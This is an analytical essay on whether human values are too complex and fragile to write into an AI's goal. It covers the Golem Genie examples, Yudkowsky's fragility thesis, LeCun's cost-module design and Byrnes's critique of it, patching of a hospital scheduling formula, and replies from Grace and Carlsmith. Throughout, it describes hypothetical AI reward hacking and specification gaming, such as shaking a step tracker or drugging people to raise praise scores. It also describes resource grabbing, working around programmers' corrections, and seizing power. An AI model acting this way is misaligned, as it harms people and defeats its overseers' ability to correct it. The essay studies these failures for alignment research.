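Imagine that an exact description of human values takes up 1,000 bytes, which is 8,000 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^8000 strings of this length. A program produces at most one string, and there are only about 2^7920 programs of 990 bytes or fewer. So at most about one string in 2^80, or one in a trillion trillion, comes from a program that is even 1% shorter than the string. (Arbital's own figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is true but far too modest. It is roughly the share of strings that a program could shorten by ten bits, not ten bytes.)

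The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked at random. The same count covers 1,000 bytes of the digits of pi and a 1,000-byte table of the positions of the planets, yet short rules can generate both. Ordinary English prose can also be compressed a good deal. To apply the count to human values, we need a reason to think that they are more like coin tosses than like the digits of pi.

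Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning, which seems to have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same abilities later let them discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a machine that behaves well on several kinds of moral problem may still fail on a new kind. This shows why it matters whether values have a simple core, but it is a weak argument that they lack one, because it assumes the point in dispute.

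The LessWrong wiki gives a better argument, based on evolution. Natural selection gave people psychological drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, and each drive now operates whether or not it still has that effect. People love their friends without calculating how many descendants this will bring them. Nothing in this process required the drives to be reducible to one another, or to any one thing.

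This makes a long description likely but doesn't prove that one is necessary. The wiki itself says that perhaps only a manageable subset of our values matters morally.

### Simple theories for a powerful genie

Trying out short rules gives more direct evidence. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They expect a highly capable machine to resemble the genie in having enormous power and following instructions literally. They then consider what such a machine might do with several well-known moral theories.

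| Instruction | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise human pleasure | Rewire people to get the greatest pleasure from lying still on the ground |
| Maximise reward signals in any mind | Build trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward set as high as it will go |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground |

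Neuroscience suggests that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, so a machine could do the rewiring in the first row by adding that gloss to whichever experience is easiest to provide. Desires may be no safer as a target, even though people want many different things. One person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's desires conflict, so replacing them all may be easier than building a world that satisfies them.

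Muehlhauser and Helm also consider strict rules, such as a ban on harming humans. Rules can conflict or leave gaps, and sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. A machine has a reason to get around a ban that is separate from its goal. Making the ban part of the goal requires someone to define "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain brings back the difficulties with pleasure.

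The two authors admit they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They name more than a dozen that they did not test and invite readers to try them. Arbital also concedes that no single demonstration rules out all the simple proposals. The failures in the table are also fairly similar, since three of the four instructions concern states of mind that a machine can produce or change directly. A theory that valued real achievements would not fail in the same way, though it might fail in another.

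In one psychology experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and the others readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, though the woman they had originally chosen looked solemn.

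This is good evidence that people are poor judges of their own preferences, but a preference can be simple even if its owner is wrong about it. Such ignorance is a separate obstacle for designers, who may fail to write down even a short formula if nobody knows what it is. The neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm review is more relevant to complexity. The brain appears to combine a habit-based way of valuing things with a goal-directed one, and usually values things relative to a reference point that keeps changing. But they suggest that the goal-directed system may be more consistent than people's behaviour, and that the values people would hold after careful reflection might be simpler than their current ones.

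### Nine digits out of ten

The fragility of value is the thesis that leaving out or altering a small part of human values can destroy most of the value of the result. In Arbital's example, a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes could be the ones requiring a conscious observer to experience the good life that the rest describe. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) compares this to dialing a ten-digit telephone number, where getting nine digits right is not enough to reach the person.

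His earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a machine that has almost all human values but doesn't share our dislike of repetition, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimised experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best experience it has found is worth 10 points an hour and the next best is worth 9.9. People would give up a tenth of a point for variety, but the machine's utility function has no term for variety, so it repeats the best experience every hour. It keeps exploring only while it expects to find something better.

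Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that values the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the opposite case, a machine makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this case is possible.

A machine may also damage whatever its goal leaves out, as Midas's wish for gold ruined his bread. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky supposes that programmers have exactly defined every value on Frankena's list and weighted each one correctly. He still doubts that they should build a machine to maximise the total, because the list may be incomplete.

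These cases make it plausible that some omissions would ruin nearly everything, but others may do little harm. A future in which nobody cared about reputation might be only slightly worse. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that "not every single blow will shatter all value", only that more than one would. The telephone comparison makes fragility look more general, because neighbouring telephone numbers usually belong to unrelated people. With map coordinates, a mistake in the last digit puts you a few metres away, while a mistake in the first may put you in another country. If values are like coordinates, which bytes designers get wrong matters more than what share they get right.

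Yudkowsky has also stated the thesis in stronger and weaker forms. In 2009 he wrote that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherited human values in detail. In 2011 he wrote only that a utility function that is 90% accurate "may not produce 90% of the utility", which is much easier to accept. The 2009 essay gives little support for the stronger claim. In it, he says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias, and that for now he will "just deliver the conclusion".

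Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* measures how good a future is by comparing it with gambles between the best achievable future and near-term extinction. If a 50–50 gamble is better than getting some other future for certain, the best future is more than twice as good as that one. You should give up a future worth 95% of the best only for a gamble with more than a 95% chance of the best. A future worth 0% is no better than extinction.

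Forethought uses this measure to describe the view that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the possible value. On this view, many others fall far short, including some that seem extremely advanced and full of things we care about. This claim is weaker than the one in Yudkowsky's essay, because a future worth 10% of the best could still be very good.

### Long descriptions and fragile ones

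Arbital uses the fragility of value to support its complexity, but either could be true without the other. A digital photograph is complex and can take up millions of bytes, yet you can still recognise the face in it after 5% of the pixels are changed. A four-digit PIN is simple, but one wrong digit makes it useless.

If values are complex but not fragile, designers have a lot to write, though a rough draft may achieve most of what they want. Values could also be simple and fragile. Suppose only the happiness of conscious beings matters. That rule is short, but a machine that followed it without the word "conscious" might fill the universe with programs that feel nothing. Designers would have a fair chance of noticing the missing word because they could check such a short rule many times, but they would still have to define consciousness.

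Misspecification is hardest to avoid if human values are both complex and fragile, because the utility function then has to be long and nearly exact. Designers may be able to handle the length alone, since programmers can test and correct programs of millions of lines. But if the goal is fragile and nobody can stop the machine, designers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes.

One commenter on Arbital's page doubts that it matters much how complex human values are, because even people who were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular formula for it. A reply argues that the complexity matters for more limited machines. If there were a simple, reliable way to tell good outcomes from catastrophes, designers could build a machine that safely carried out modest orders, and people could leave the question of humanity's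 long-term future open. But if values are complex even for modest orders, it may be hard to get a machine to paint all the cars pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars.

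## The case that a goal that can be read can be corrected

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had helped to alarm Wiener, answered him in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules. On this view, people can trace whatever a machine does wrong to something a person wrote, and then rewrite that part. Wiener had already rejected the conclusion that people can therefore change a machine's policy whenever they like.

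Samuel's account fits the hospital's scheduling program. Nobody at the hospital intended to refuse patients, but the refusals follow from the managers' formula, which makes them a subsidiary intention in his sense. So he can be right about where a machine's aims come from even when the result is bad. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* grants that a very capable machine would still only execute the code people wrote, and then asks how those people can ensure that its objectives are correct.

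Samuel kept to his view. He called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). But hardly any machines in those two decades made their own plans in the open world, so the experience tested his view only weakly.

### A planner that minimises written costs

LeCun's objective-driven design is a modern plan for building machines whose aims come from their designers in this way. He described it in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and presented its modules in slides for a talk (LeCun, 2023). A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change if the machine took a given action. A cost module scores the predicted states. An actor then searches for the sequence of actions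 with the lowest total cost, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

A cost is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the machine prefers low numbers. In simplified form, the cost of a plan is:

C(plan) = T(plan) + w₁G₁(plan) + w₂G₂(plan) + …

T measures how badly the plan does at the task, each G measures how badly it breaks one guardrail, and each weight w sets how much that guardrail matters. For a robot that fetches coffee, T might be the minutes until the coffee arrives and G₁ the number of people the robot bumps into. With w₁ = 100, the robot would accept a delay of up to 100 minutes to avoid one collision.

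LeCun wants designers to hard-wire the basic costs. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes passages in which he writes that the "Intrinsic Cost" module must be immutable, closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. A separate critic learns to predict future costs. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* adds that the configurator might only set the relative weights of a few hard-coded drives, which would make the agent easier to control and predict.

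A cost function that nobody may modify could still be corrected if, as one commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests, the module stays fixed within one version of the machine and engineers revise it cautiously between versions. This reading is sensible, and LeCun does expect revisions. In a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without "safeguard terms". He also thought it would be rather incompetent to have no way to add terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.

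His recent statements are similar. In 2025 he said that built-in guardrails would make future systems safe by construction, and compared the risk to that of flying, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In 2026 he told Fortune that recent rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain programs (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). In Seoul that October, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). But a sandbox limits what an agent can do, whereas a guardrail term changes which plan has the lowest cost, so engineers could seal every sandbox and still have the wrong terms in the objective.

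### What designers gain from a formula

The case for explicit goals is strongest when someone has just noticed a failure, because an error in a formula can be located. After the first refusals, a manager at the hospital can point to the word "admitted" and to the missing credit for treating people. In a trained network, the same fault might be spread over millions of numbers.

A change to a formula also has a known scope. If designers add a penalty w × G, the cost of each plan rises by exactly w × G(plan), and any two plans with the same G keep their order. For example, if they add a penalty for spilling coffee, a robot comparing two routes on which it would spill the same amount makes the same choice as before, so it has not become more careless about collisions. Engineers who retrain a network to fix one behaviour have no such guarantee about the others. The guarantee for formulas covers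 only the change in each plan's cost and the order of pairs with equal G, so the plan that now has the lowest cost may be one that nobody has looked at.

Other people can audit the text too. A regulator or a nurse can read the hospital's formula without the designers' help, and can compare two versions line by line to see what changed. (How much such readers would catch is a separate question.)

Testing the formula before using it may be the most useful thing designers can do. LeCun's planner already needs a world model, so engineers could run it on thousands of simulated days and look at the plans it picks. The hospital's program would have refused the difficult cases in the first simulation, where no real patient would have gone untreated. This partly answers the objection that designers cannot foresee perverse plans, because they only have to recognise one when the planner produces it.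 But the test covers only what the simulation includes, so a simulation without ambulances cannot reveal a plan that misuses them.

Ordinary engineering works similarly. The first specification for a product is usually wrong somewhere, so engineers build a prototype, watch what happens and revise. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes the AI equivalent as "the usual agent debugging loop". Programmers train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes is a sharp critic of designs like LeCun's, but he calls this a great approach for today that will stay great for a while, and disagrees with LeCun about what happens after that.

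### Patching the hospital's formula

The hospital's managers have already corrected their formula once. It now gives ten points for each patient treated and subtracts the total hours waited, so hiring staff scores highest, with 800 points. Suppose they then buy a better program that finds two more plans (the numbers are again invented).

It could leave patients in their ambulances and admit each one only when a doctor is free. All 100 get treated, and the recorded wait is six minutes each, but the actual wait is four hours. Or it could free beds by sending current patients home too early. That cuts the wait to half an hour, but 30 of the patients sent home fall ill again and come back.

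| Plan | Current formula | Waiting counted from arrival | Also minus 10 per returning patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold patients in ambulances | 990 | 600 | 600 |
| Send patients home too early | 950 | 950 | 650 |
| Hire more staff | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Reschedule appointments | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Refuse difficult cases | 380 | 380 | 380 |

Each patch does what the managers wrote it to do. Counting from arrival blocks the ambulance plan, but the program moves to the next plan on the list, which is also bad. Yudkowsky's patches to the Outcome Pump had the same result. Byrnes points to a 2016 essay whose title, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, describes the pattern. The new plan is often similar to the one the designers blocked, because whatever made the old plan score well still earns points.

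In this table, however, two patches are enough. Patching ends once the best acceptable plan outscores every unwanted one. If each patch removes at least one unwanted plan and leaves the other scores alone, the managers need at most one patch for each unwanted plan that initially scores above hiring. A critic who claims that patches never converge has to argue that there are enormously many such plans, or that new ones keep turning up. Better search can turn up new ones. The managers' first repair was adequate for the old program, but it failed because they bought a program that could find more plans.

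### Failures that nobody has listed

Designers could try to write all the patches beforehand. Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. In their example, an AI asked to improve a user's fitness might receive a reward based on the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes points out that the AI could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or force them to exercise on pain of death. A designer who hears about the paint shaker can require that the tracker stay on the user's wrist, but the AI could still force the user to exercise.

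Silver and Sutton also want revision to be partly automatic. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts how it combines the measurements. Byrnes imagines such a system choosing weights for 100 measurable quantities. He argues that if every combination is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, adjusting the weights only moves the system around in a "snake pit". He gives examples to support the premise that every combination is dangerous, but doesn't prove it.

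But adjusting weights cannot supply a missing term. Under the hospital's formula after the first patch, early discharge beats hiring whatever positive weights the managers choose, because both treat 100 people and early discharge has the shorter wait. To fix this, the managers have to think of counting the patients who come back. The same limit would apply to LeCun's configurator if it could only change the weights of hard-coded drives.

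A patch may also exclude less than its name suggests. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can only deduct points for lies that somebody or something detects. An auditor would probably approve a term called "lying", yet the agent would lose no points for a plan with undetectable lies.

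### The cost function nobody has written

Byrnes's main criticism of LeCun's design is that it leaves out the part that would make it safe. Byrnes accepts much of the architecture and thinks it might lead to a controllable machine if someone works out what code to put in the Intrinsic Cost module. LeCun's paper contains no code for the module, only suggestions, including equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and praise, and feeling good when nearby people are joyful.

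Some of these suggestions make the machine harder to control. If a low battery adds to the cost, the robot can lower its expected cost by securing its own supply of electricity, whether or not people want it to. Designers could delete the battery term, but Byrnes thinks the machine may not work at all without curiosity. Even a useful goal like designing a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to acquire resources.

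The social drives are supposed to make up for this. LeCun doesn't say how to build them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether one is praising the robot and whether one is in pain. Engineers then train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain given a negative weight, and freeze the network inside the cost module.

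Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they thank it for keeping the drip on. The scene might score ten out of ten for interaction, joy, company and praise, and zero for pain. He thinks something like this is pretty likely, though he doesn't claim that this exact outcome follows.

The frozen network may misjudge scenes unlike those people rated, and the critic may mispredict the cost of plans unlike any the robot has tried. Such errors would sometimes turn up by chance, but a planner that searches for low costs will tend to find them. In one of Byrnes's examples, the robot edits films of happy people and discovers that certain odd textures produce extremely good scores. He thinks engineers could not easily fix this even if they could reproduce it on their own computers, because nobody knows how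 to make a network reliable against inputs that a search has selected because they fool it.

If Byrnes has guessed right, the cost function is hard-wired but not fully readable. An auditor would see a term for human joy and its weight, but couldn't read the definition of joy inside the network. The auditor could locate an error in the term or its weight and know the scope of a change there, but couldn't do the same for the definition. If designers used only terms they could write out, such as battery charge or distance from a person, the goal would be readable but crude.

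A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network with unfamiliar scenes. But people would then have to rate descriptions they may not understand. And because the world model keeps learning, the meaning of those descriptions could shift, which would change the effect of a fixed formula. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might address Byrnes's criticisms.

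LeCun's defenders can fairly say that his paper is a sketch and treats every other module just as briefly. Byrnes anticipates this and replies that a plan for creating a new intelligent species should not postpone the question of whether that species will care about people. His reply is about which work should come first, and it gives no reason to think the missing code can't be written.

### Living through the early mistakes

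Revision also depends on people noticing a failure and being able to try again. Aviation, LeCun's own comparison, meets both conditions. A crash is terrible for those on board, but other people survive to investigate it and change the next aircraft.

Suppose instead that each new version of a machine has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and that the designers need 50 versions to get the goal right. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the same risk for every version. If the worst any version can do is ruin one day at the hospital, making 50 attempts is a good way to find a decent formula.

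Another reason Byrnes expects the debugging loop to fail is that a capable enough planner would work around its programmers' attempts to correct it. The argument from irreversible mistakes doesn't depend on this, because a machine that never interfered with its programmers could still do something they couldn't undo.

He also worries about how people will interpret their successes. There may be warning signs before a serious failure, and he expects programmers to patch them away, congratulate themselves and carry on. The hospital's managers might well feel safer after two successful repairs, but they would be right to only if the patches had dealt with most of the bad plans that the next program could find.

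### Where patching is good enough

The case against patching is weak when an agent can't do much. Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, concedes this for a tic-tac-toe program that won by making its opponent crash. Such a program can do no real harm, and its programmers can always patch each exploit after it appears, until the program plays as they intended. The hospital could get a similar advantage by limiting its program to recommending plans. The managers would then read about the ambulance plan before any patient had to wait in an ambulance, although they could still miss a plan whose harm was harder to see.

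Narrow tasks help too. Byrnes accepts that a goal such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour might remove much of the incentive for drastic plans, but he objects that it would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He similarly expects people to reduce a penalty for unfamiliar plans once they are disappointed with the results. Those are predictions about what developers will choose, and a hospital that only wants tomorrow's schedule has little reason to reduce the penalty.

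Some patches are also much broader than others. Counting waiting time from arrival rules out holding patients in ambulances, but also hiding them in corridors or a car park. A few patches this broad could prevent an unlimited number of failures, including some that nobody had thought of. The critics have not shown that designers of more powerful machines will be unable to find such patches.

Byrnes's evidence is that researchers have had agents of this type for decades and still don't know how to write a cost function that would be safe for a powerful one. This suggests the problem is hard, but by his own account programmers have managed with constrained settings and patches, so most have had little practical need to solve it. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists and has spent years looking for one.

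## The case that values are simpler, or errors less costly

A safe cost function would be much easier to find if the right goal had a short description, or if a roughly right goal were good enough. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone may think that only pleasure matters and still expect a slightly wrong definition of pleasure to be disastrous. An approximation may also be good enough for someone who thinks that values are extremely complicated.

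### A goal with one item

Arbital mentions the philosopher Jeremy Bentham as an early example of someone who tried to reduce all human value to pleasure. Classical hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and suffering the only thing bad for its own sake. If they also think that everyone's feelings count equally, they can write the whole of morality as a utility function:

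U = total pleasure − total suffering

Frankena's list has eighteen entries, and this formula has two terms.

Hedonists have better arguments than the simplicity of their theory. Anyone in severe pain knows directly that it is bad, but it is hard to say the same about the value of a good reputation that nobody ever enjoys. Critics answer that people can sensibly ask whether pleasure is always good, for instance when someone enjoys cruelty. Hedonists reply that the cruel person's pleasure may be good in itself and still do harm through its effects, and that a judgement about the whole situation includes both. If one person's pleasure is good because of how it feels, it also seems arbitrary to ignore the same feeling in somebody else.

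A machine that maximised this formula would change most of the world. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. It runs euphoric digital minds without any mental faculty that pleasure does not require. Humans would probably not survive, because simulating a human brain is an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

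Most people would call that a catastrophe and a clear case of perverse instantiation, but a consistent hedonist would call it a success as long as the minds really felt something. So the example cannot refute hedonism by itself, though it shows how much someone has to accept to use the short formula.

### Defining pleasure

Bostrom adds that his AI would exploit any computational shortcuts that its definition of pleasure allowed. Someone has to write that definition, and it must assign a number to any physical system, including kinds that nobody has built yet.

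If a computer runs two exact copies of the same happy mind, is there twice as much pleasure or the same amount? In a paper about duplicated brains, Bostrom argues that a copy of a brain in pain adds more pain. Otherwise, torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere, which he finds farfetched. His answer is plausible, but it has large consequences for a machine that maximises pleasure. If copies count, the machine can find the single best moment and run it everywhere, rather than having to keep finding different ones.

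The definition must also include a measure of how strong a feeling is. A program might store its level of pleasure as a number in memory, and it would be odd if changing a 10 to a 100 made the program ten times more valuable. The designers also have to decide whether to add up pleasure or average it. Both worlds and all the figures in the table are invented.

| World | People | Net pleasure per person | Total | Average |
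|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Large | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 |

The formulas for the total and the average differ by a single division, but they rank the two worlds in opposite order. A machine that maximises the total picks the large world, with the small one scoring a billionth as much, while a machine that maximises the average picks the small world, with the large one scoring a hundredth as much.

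These questions make a one-item goal harder to get right without necessarily making it long. If designers faced ten of them, each with two possible answers, recording the right answers would take only ten bits. Designers who tossed coins would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. A hedonist can therefore be right that the formula is short and still have little chance of writing the correct one. (Defining pleasure in a physical system is surely harder than answering ten yes-or-no questions.)

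### How does anyone know that values are complex?

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, questioned whether values are complex without relying on hedonism. Evolution explains why people have many separate drives, but a designer may want to give a machine the values that people would endorse after thinking everything through. Nobody has finished that thinking, so Dai asked how anyone knows that those values are complex too.

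Some of the complexity in human behaviour clearly doesn't belong in a goal. No designer would include the random swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, or how easily some people become addicted to gambling. Dai thought that boredom might not belong either. When Dai looked for a reason to object to a future of the same pleasure over and over, Dai found a dislike of things that seem too easy, and behind it perhaps a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. That seemed a poor basis for deciding the future of the universe. On this view, people have to build a utility function out of their intuitions, and they need a reason for each thing they include.

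In the discussion that followed, one participant answered that very few possible value systems are simple. A human brain holds so much detail that expecting it all to reduce to a short summary is like expecting the air in a room to arrange itself in a regular grid. This argument has the same weakness as counting random strings, because reflection isn't a random draw, and people who reflect on their principles often try to simplify them.

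A better reply is that people with certain values, such as a love of variety or of their own children, will probably reflect in ways that preserve those values. Whether someone ends up with complex or simple values may also depend on whether they started out suspicious or fond of simple theories. In that case, there may be no single answer to how complex "human values on reflection" are.

Dai's question exposes a gap in the evolutionary argument. Arbital concedes a similar point, that nobody can definitely establish the complexity of value without first settling what makes a value correct. But its thesis covers only formulas that designers could find and rely on, so a short formula that nobody could recognise as correct would not refute it.

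Dai concluded that if the right values might be simple, people could perhaps work them out within a few decades and write them into a machine, and should not dismiss that plan in advance. Another participant objected that utilitarians had made little progress in sixty years on questions like how to identify pleasure or compare infinite worlds. Dai answered that until recently, utilitarians had had little reason to state their theories precisely enough for a computer.

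The comment on Arbital's page about people who want only diamond also applies to hedonists. Someone convinced that only pleasure matters, but undecided about whether copies count, isn't ready to commit irrevocably to a formula. If values were simple, a hand-written goal would be fully workable, because designers could write the right formula and people could read it. But the designers would first have to find the formula and have good grounds for trusting it. Until then, they need a machine whose goal they can still change.

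### Faces without noses

The second dissent questions the fragility of values rather than their complexity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, first made the argument in 2019 and developed it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that Yudkowsky's examples all remove a component, such as boredom, entirely, which is a strange example of a small error.

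You could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from photographs almost never does. Grace looked at faces from a website that generates them and found hardly any with an unusual shape, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks that people who forget boredom when they write down human values from memory are making the same kind of mistake as the child.

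A machine that learned values from a lot of data would make other mistakes. It might have a slightly different concept of justice, or give satisfaction a little too much weight relative to joy. Grace doesn't know how to describe a difference this small that would be catastrophic.

Most of this doesn't help someone writing a goal by hand. Grace's defence of learned values grants that people who write values from memory leave out essentials, much as they might forget the nose when describing a face. But in 2019 she also suggested that the alarming examples come from a writer who spends an hour imagining the errors of someone who hasn't thought about the problem. If a hundred people spent a hundred years on a very detailed description, she could imagine it coming quite close, though she had no good sense of how far off it would be. Such a team would be very unlikely to forget consciousness.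 It is much less clear whether they would also catch the mistakes that only a powerful optimiser could exploit.

The face comparison also has a gap, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for the outcome with the highest score. A fairer test would take a network that scores how face-like images are and search for the image it scores highest. Researchers who have run this kind of search on image-recognition networks, without extra constraints, have tended to get noise and odd repeated patterns. Nobody uses image generators this way, as Grace's defenders can point out, so her evidence applies much better to machines that behave typically than to maximisers.

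Grace's second argument doesn't depend on faces. Even after long reflection, different people would probably hold somewhat different values, so human values occupy a region rather than a single point. If a machine's values fall inside that region, the result should be no worse on average than a future run by other people. Perfect agreement is therefore too strict a standard, but Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research proposal, takes a similar position. It predicts that a substantial share of the approximate values AI systems might really end up with would lead to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimisation, and that another substantial share would turn out well.

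In 2019 Grace also noticed that the usual argument assumes that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence slowly, a moderate error matters less, because people may be able to correct the systems faster than their influence grows. Laws and social pressure already correct companies in a similar way when their aims differ from the public's.

### How much optimisation it takes

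The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to make the fragility claim more precise. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), he takes its broad lesson to be that *extreme* optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless world. He has also described it in terms of two agents whose values differ slightly. If one optimises the future very intensely, the other will find the result very low in value. This definition applies in both directions, so the machine may dislike our ideal future as much as we dislike its own.

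The best formal argument Carlsmith has found that small differences between utility functions can matter greatly uses a version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. Two utility functions may agree well over a limited range of options. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger range, where they may no longer agree, so the outcome that scores highest on one may be no better than a random outcome on the other. Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the functions stop agreeing.

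The total and average formulas show what he means by extreme. If a health minister can only decide whether to open a clinic, both formulas favor opening it, because it makes the existing population happier. They favor drastically different outcomes once a machine can choose how many people will ever exist. The formulas are the same in both cases, but the machine has more options than the minister.

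Some pairs of values are not fragile, because maximising one can also satisfy the other. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied with a universe rearranged by a paperclip maximiser. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may also accept that universe, as long as paperclips cannot suffer.

Carlsmith also suspects that paperclips make fragility look more obvious than it is. They are very far from anything people value, so they are a poor example of *slightly* wrong values. The example also brings in assumptions about the machine that have nothing to do with paperclips:

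- The machine's score grows in proportion to its resources, so it always wants more.
- It cares equally about all times, however distant.
- It values only one thing.

The first assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a machine gets 99% of its possible score from a single factory and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. If it tries to seize control and fails, it gets nothing, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. A machine whose score is proportional to its resources, and which would otherwise own a millionth of all resources, should try at any chance above one in a million. But if success is certain, even the first machine gains by trying.

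Designers who write a goal by hand can cap the score, set a deadline and include several terms, but none of these measures supplies a missing value. A machine with a hundred terms may still have none for freedom, and all hundred may compete for whatever freedom requires.

### Would people be paperclip maximisers to each other?

If slight differences in values are enough to ruin the future under extreme optimisation, the differences between people's values should be enough too. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or a life of bliss inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of futures that have lost their value. Classical and negative utilitarians have a lot in common, including their style of argument, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians,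 who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

Even hedonists might regard each other's universes as nearly worthless if one group settles on "hedonium-1" and another on a slightly different "hedonium-2". Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the conclusion that you can trust only your present self, because reading a book might change your values slightly.

Carlsmith does not hold this view, and doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks that very many people would do far better than paperclips. But he argues that anyone who uses the fragility argument against AI should explain why it doesn't also apply to people. One possible answer is that people would converge on reflection, but this is an empirical claim and he has seen no good defence of it. In a later essay, he gives a partial answer, that AIs differ from people psychologically much more than people differ from one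 another.

Grace argues from the differences between people's values that some error must be tolerable. A pessimist can reply that people tolerate these differences because no one has ever had the power to reshape the universe.

### Filters instead of targets

The later essay, from 2025, replies to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give powerful AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic, accepts that if a machine optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes, and its values aren't exactly right, the resulting world will be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks people need AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, rather than such a machine, and that this goal tolerates more error.

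One reason is that refusals of this kind concern actions rather than outcomes. An AI that will not lie checks whether its next action would be a lie and, if so, refuses, even if telling the truth now means that it will tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so it has no reason to take control of the world to prevent them.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is dangerous only if one of those differences turns up in a situation where it could do serious harm. You can trust two honest people even if they disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases. Similarly, he argues, a program needs a less accurate concept of a cat to recognise cats in ordinary photographs than to design the most cat-like image possible.

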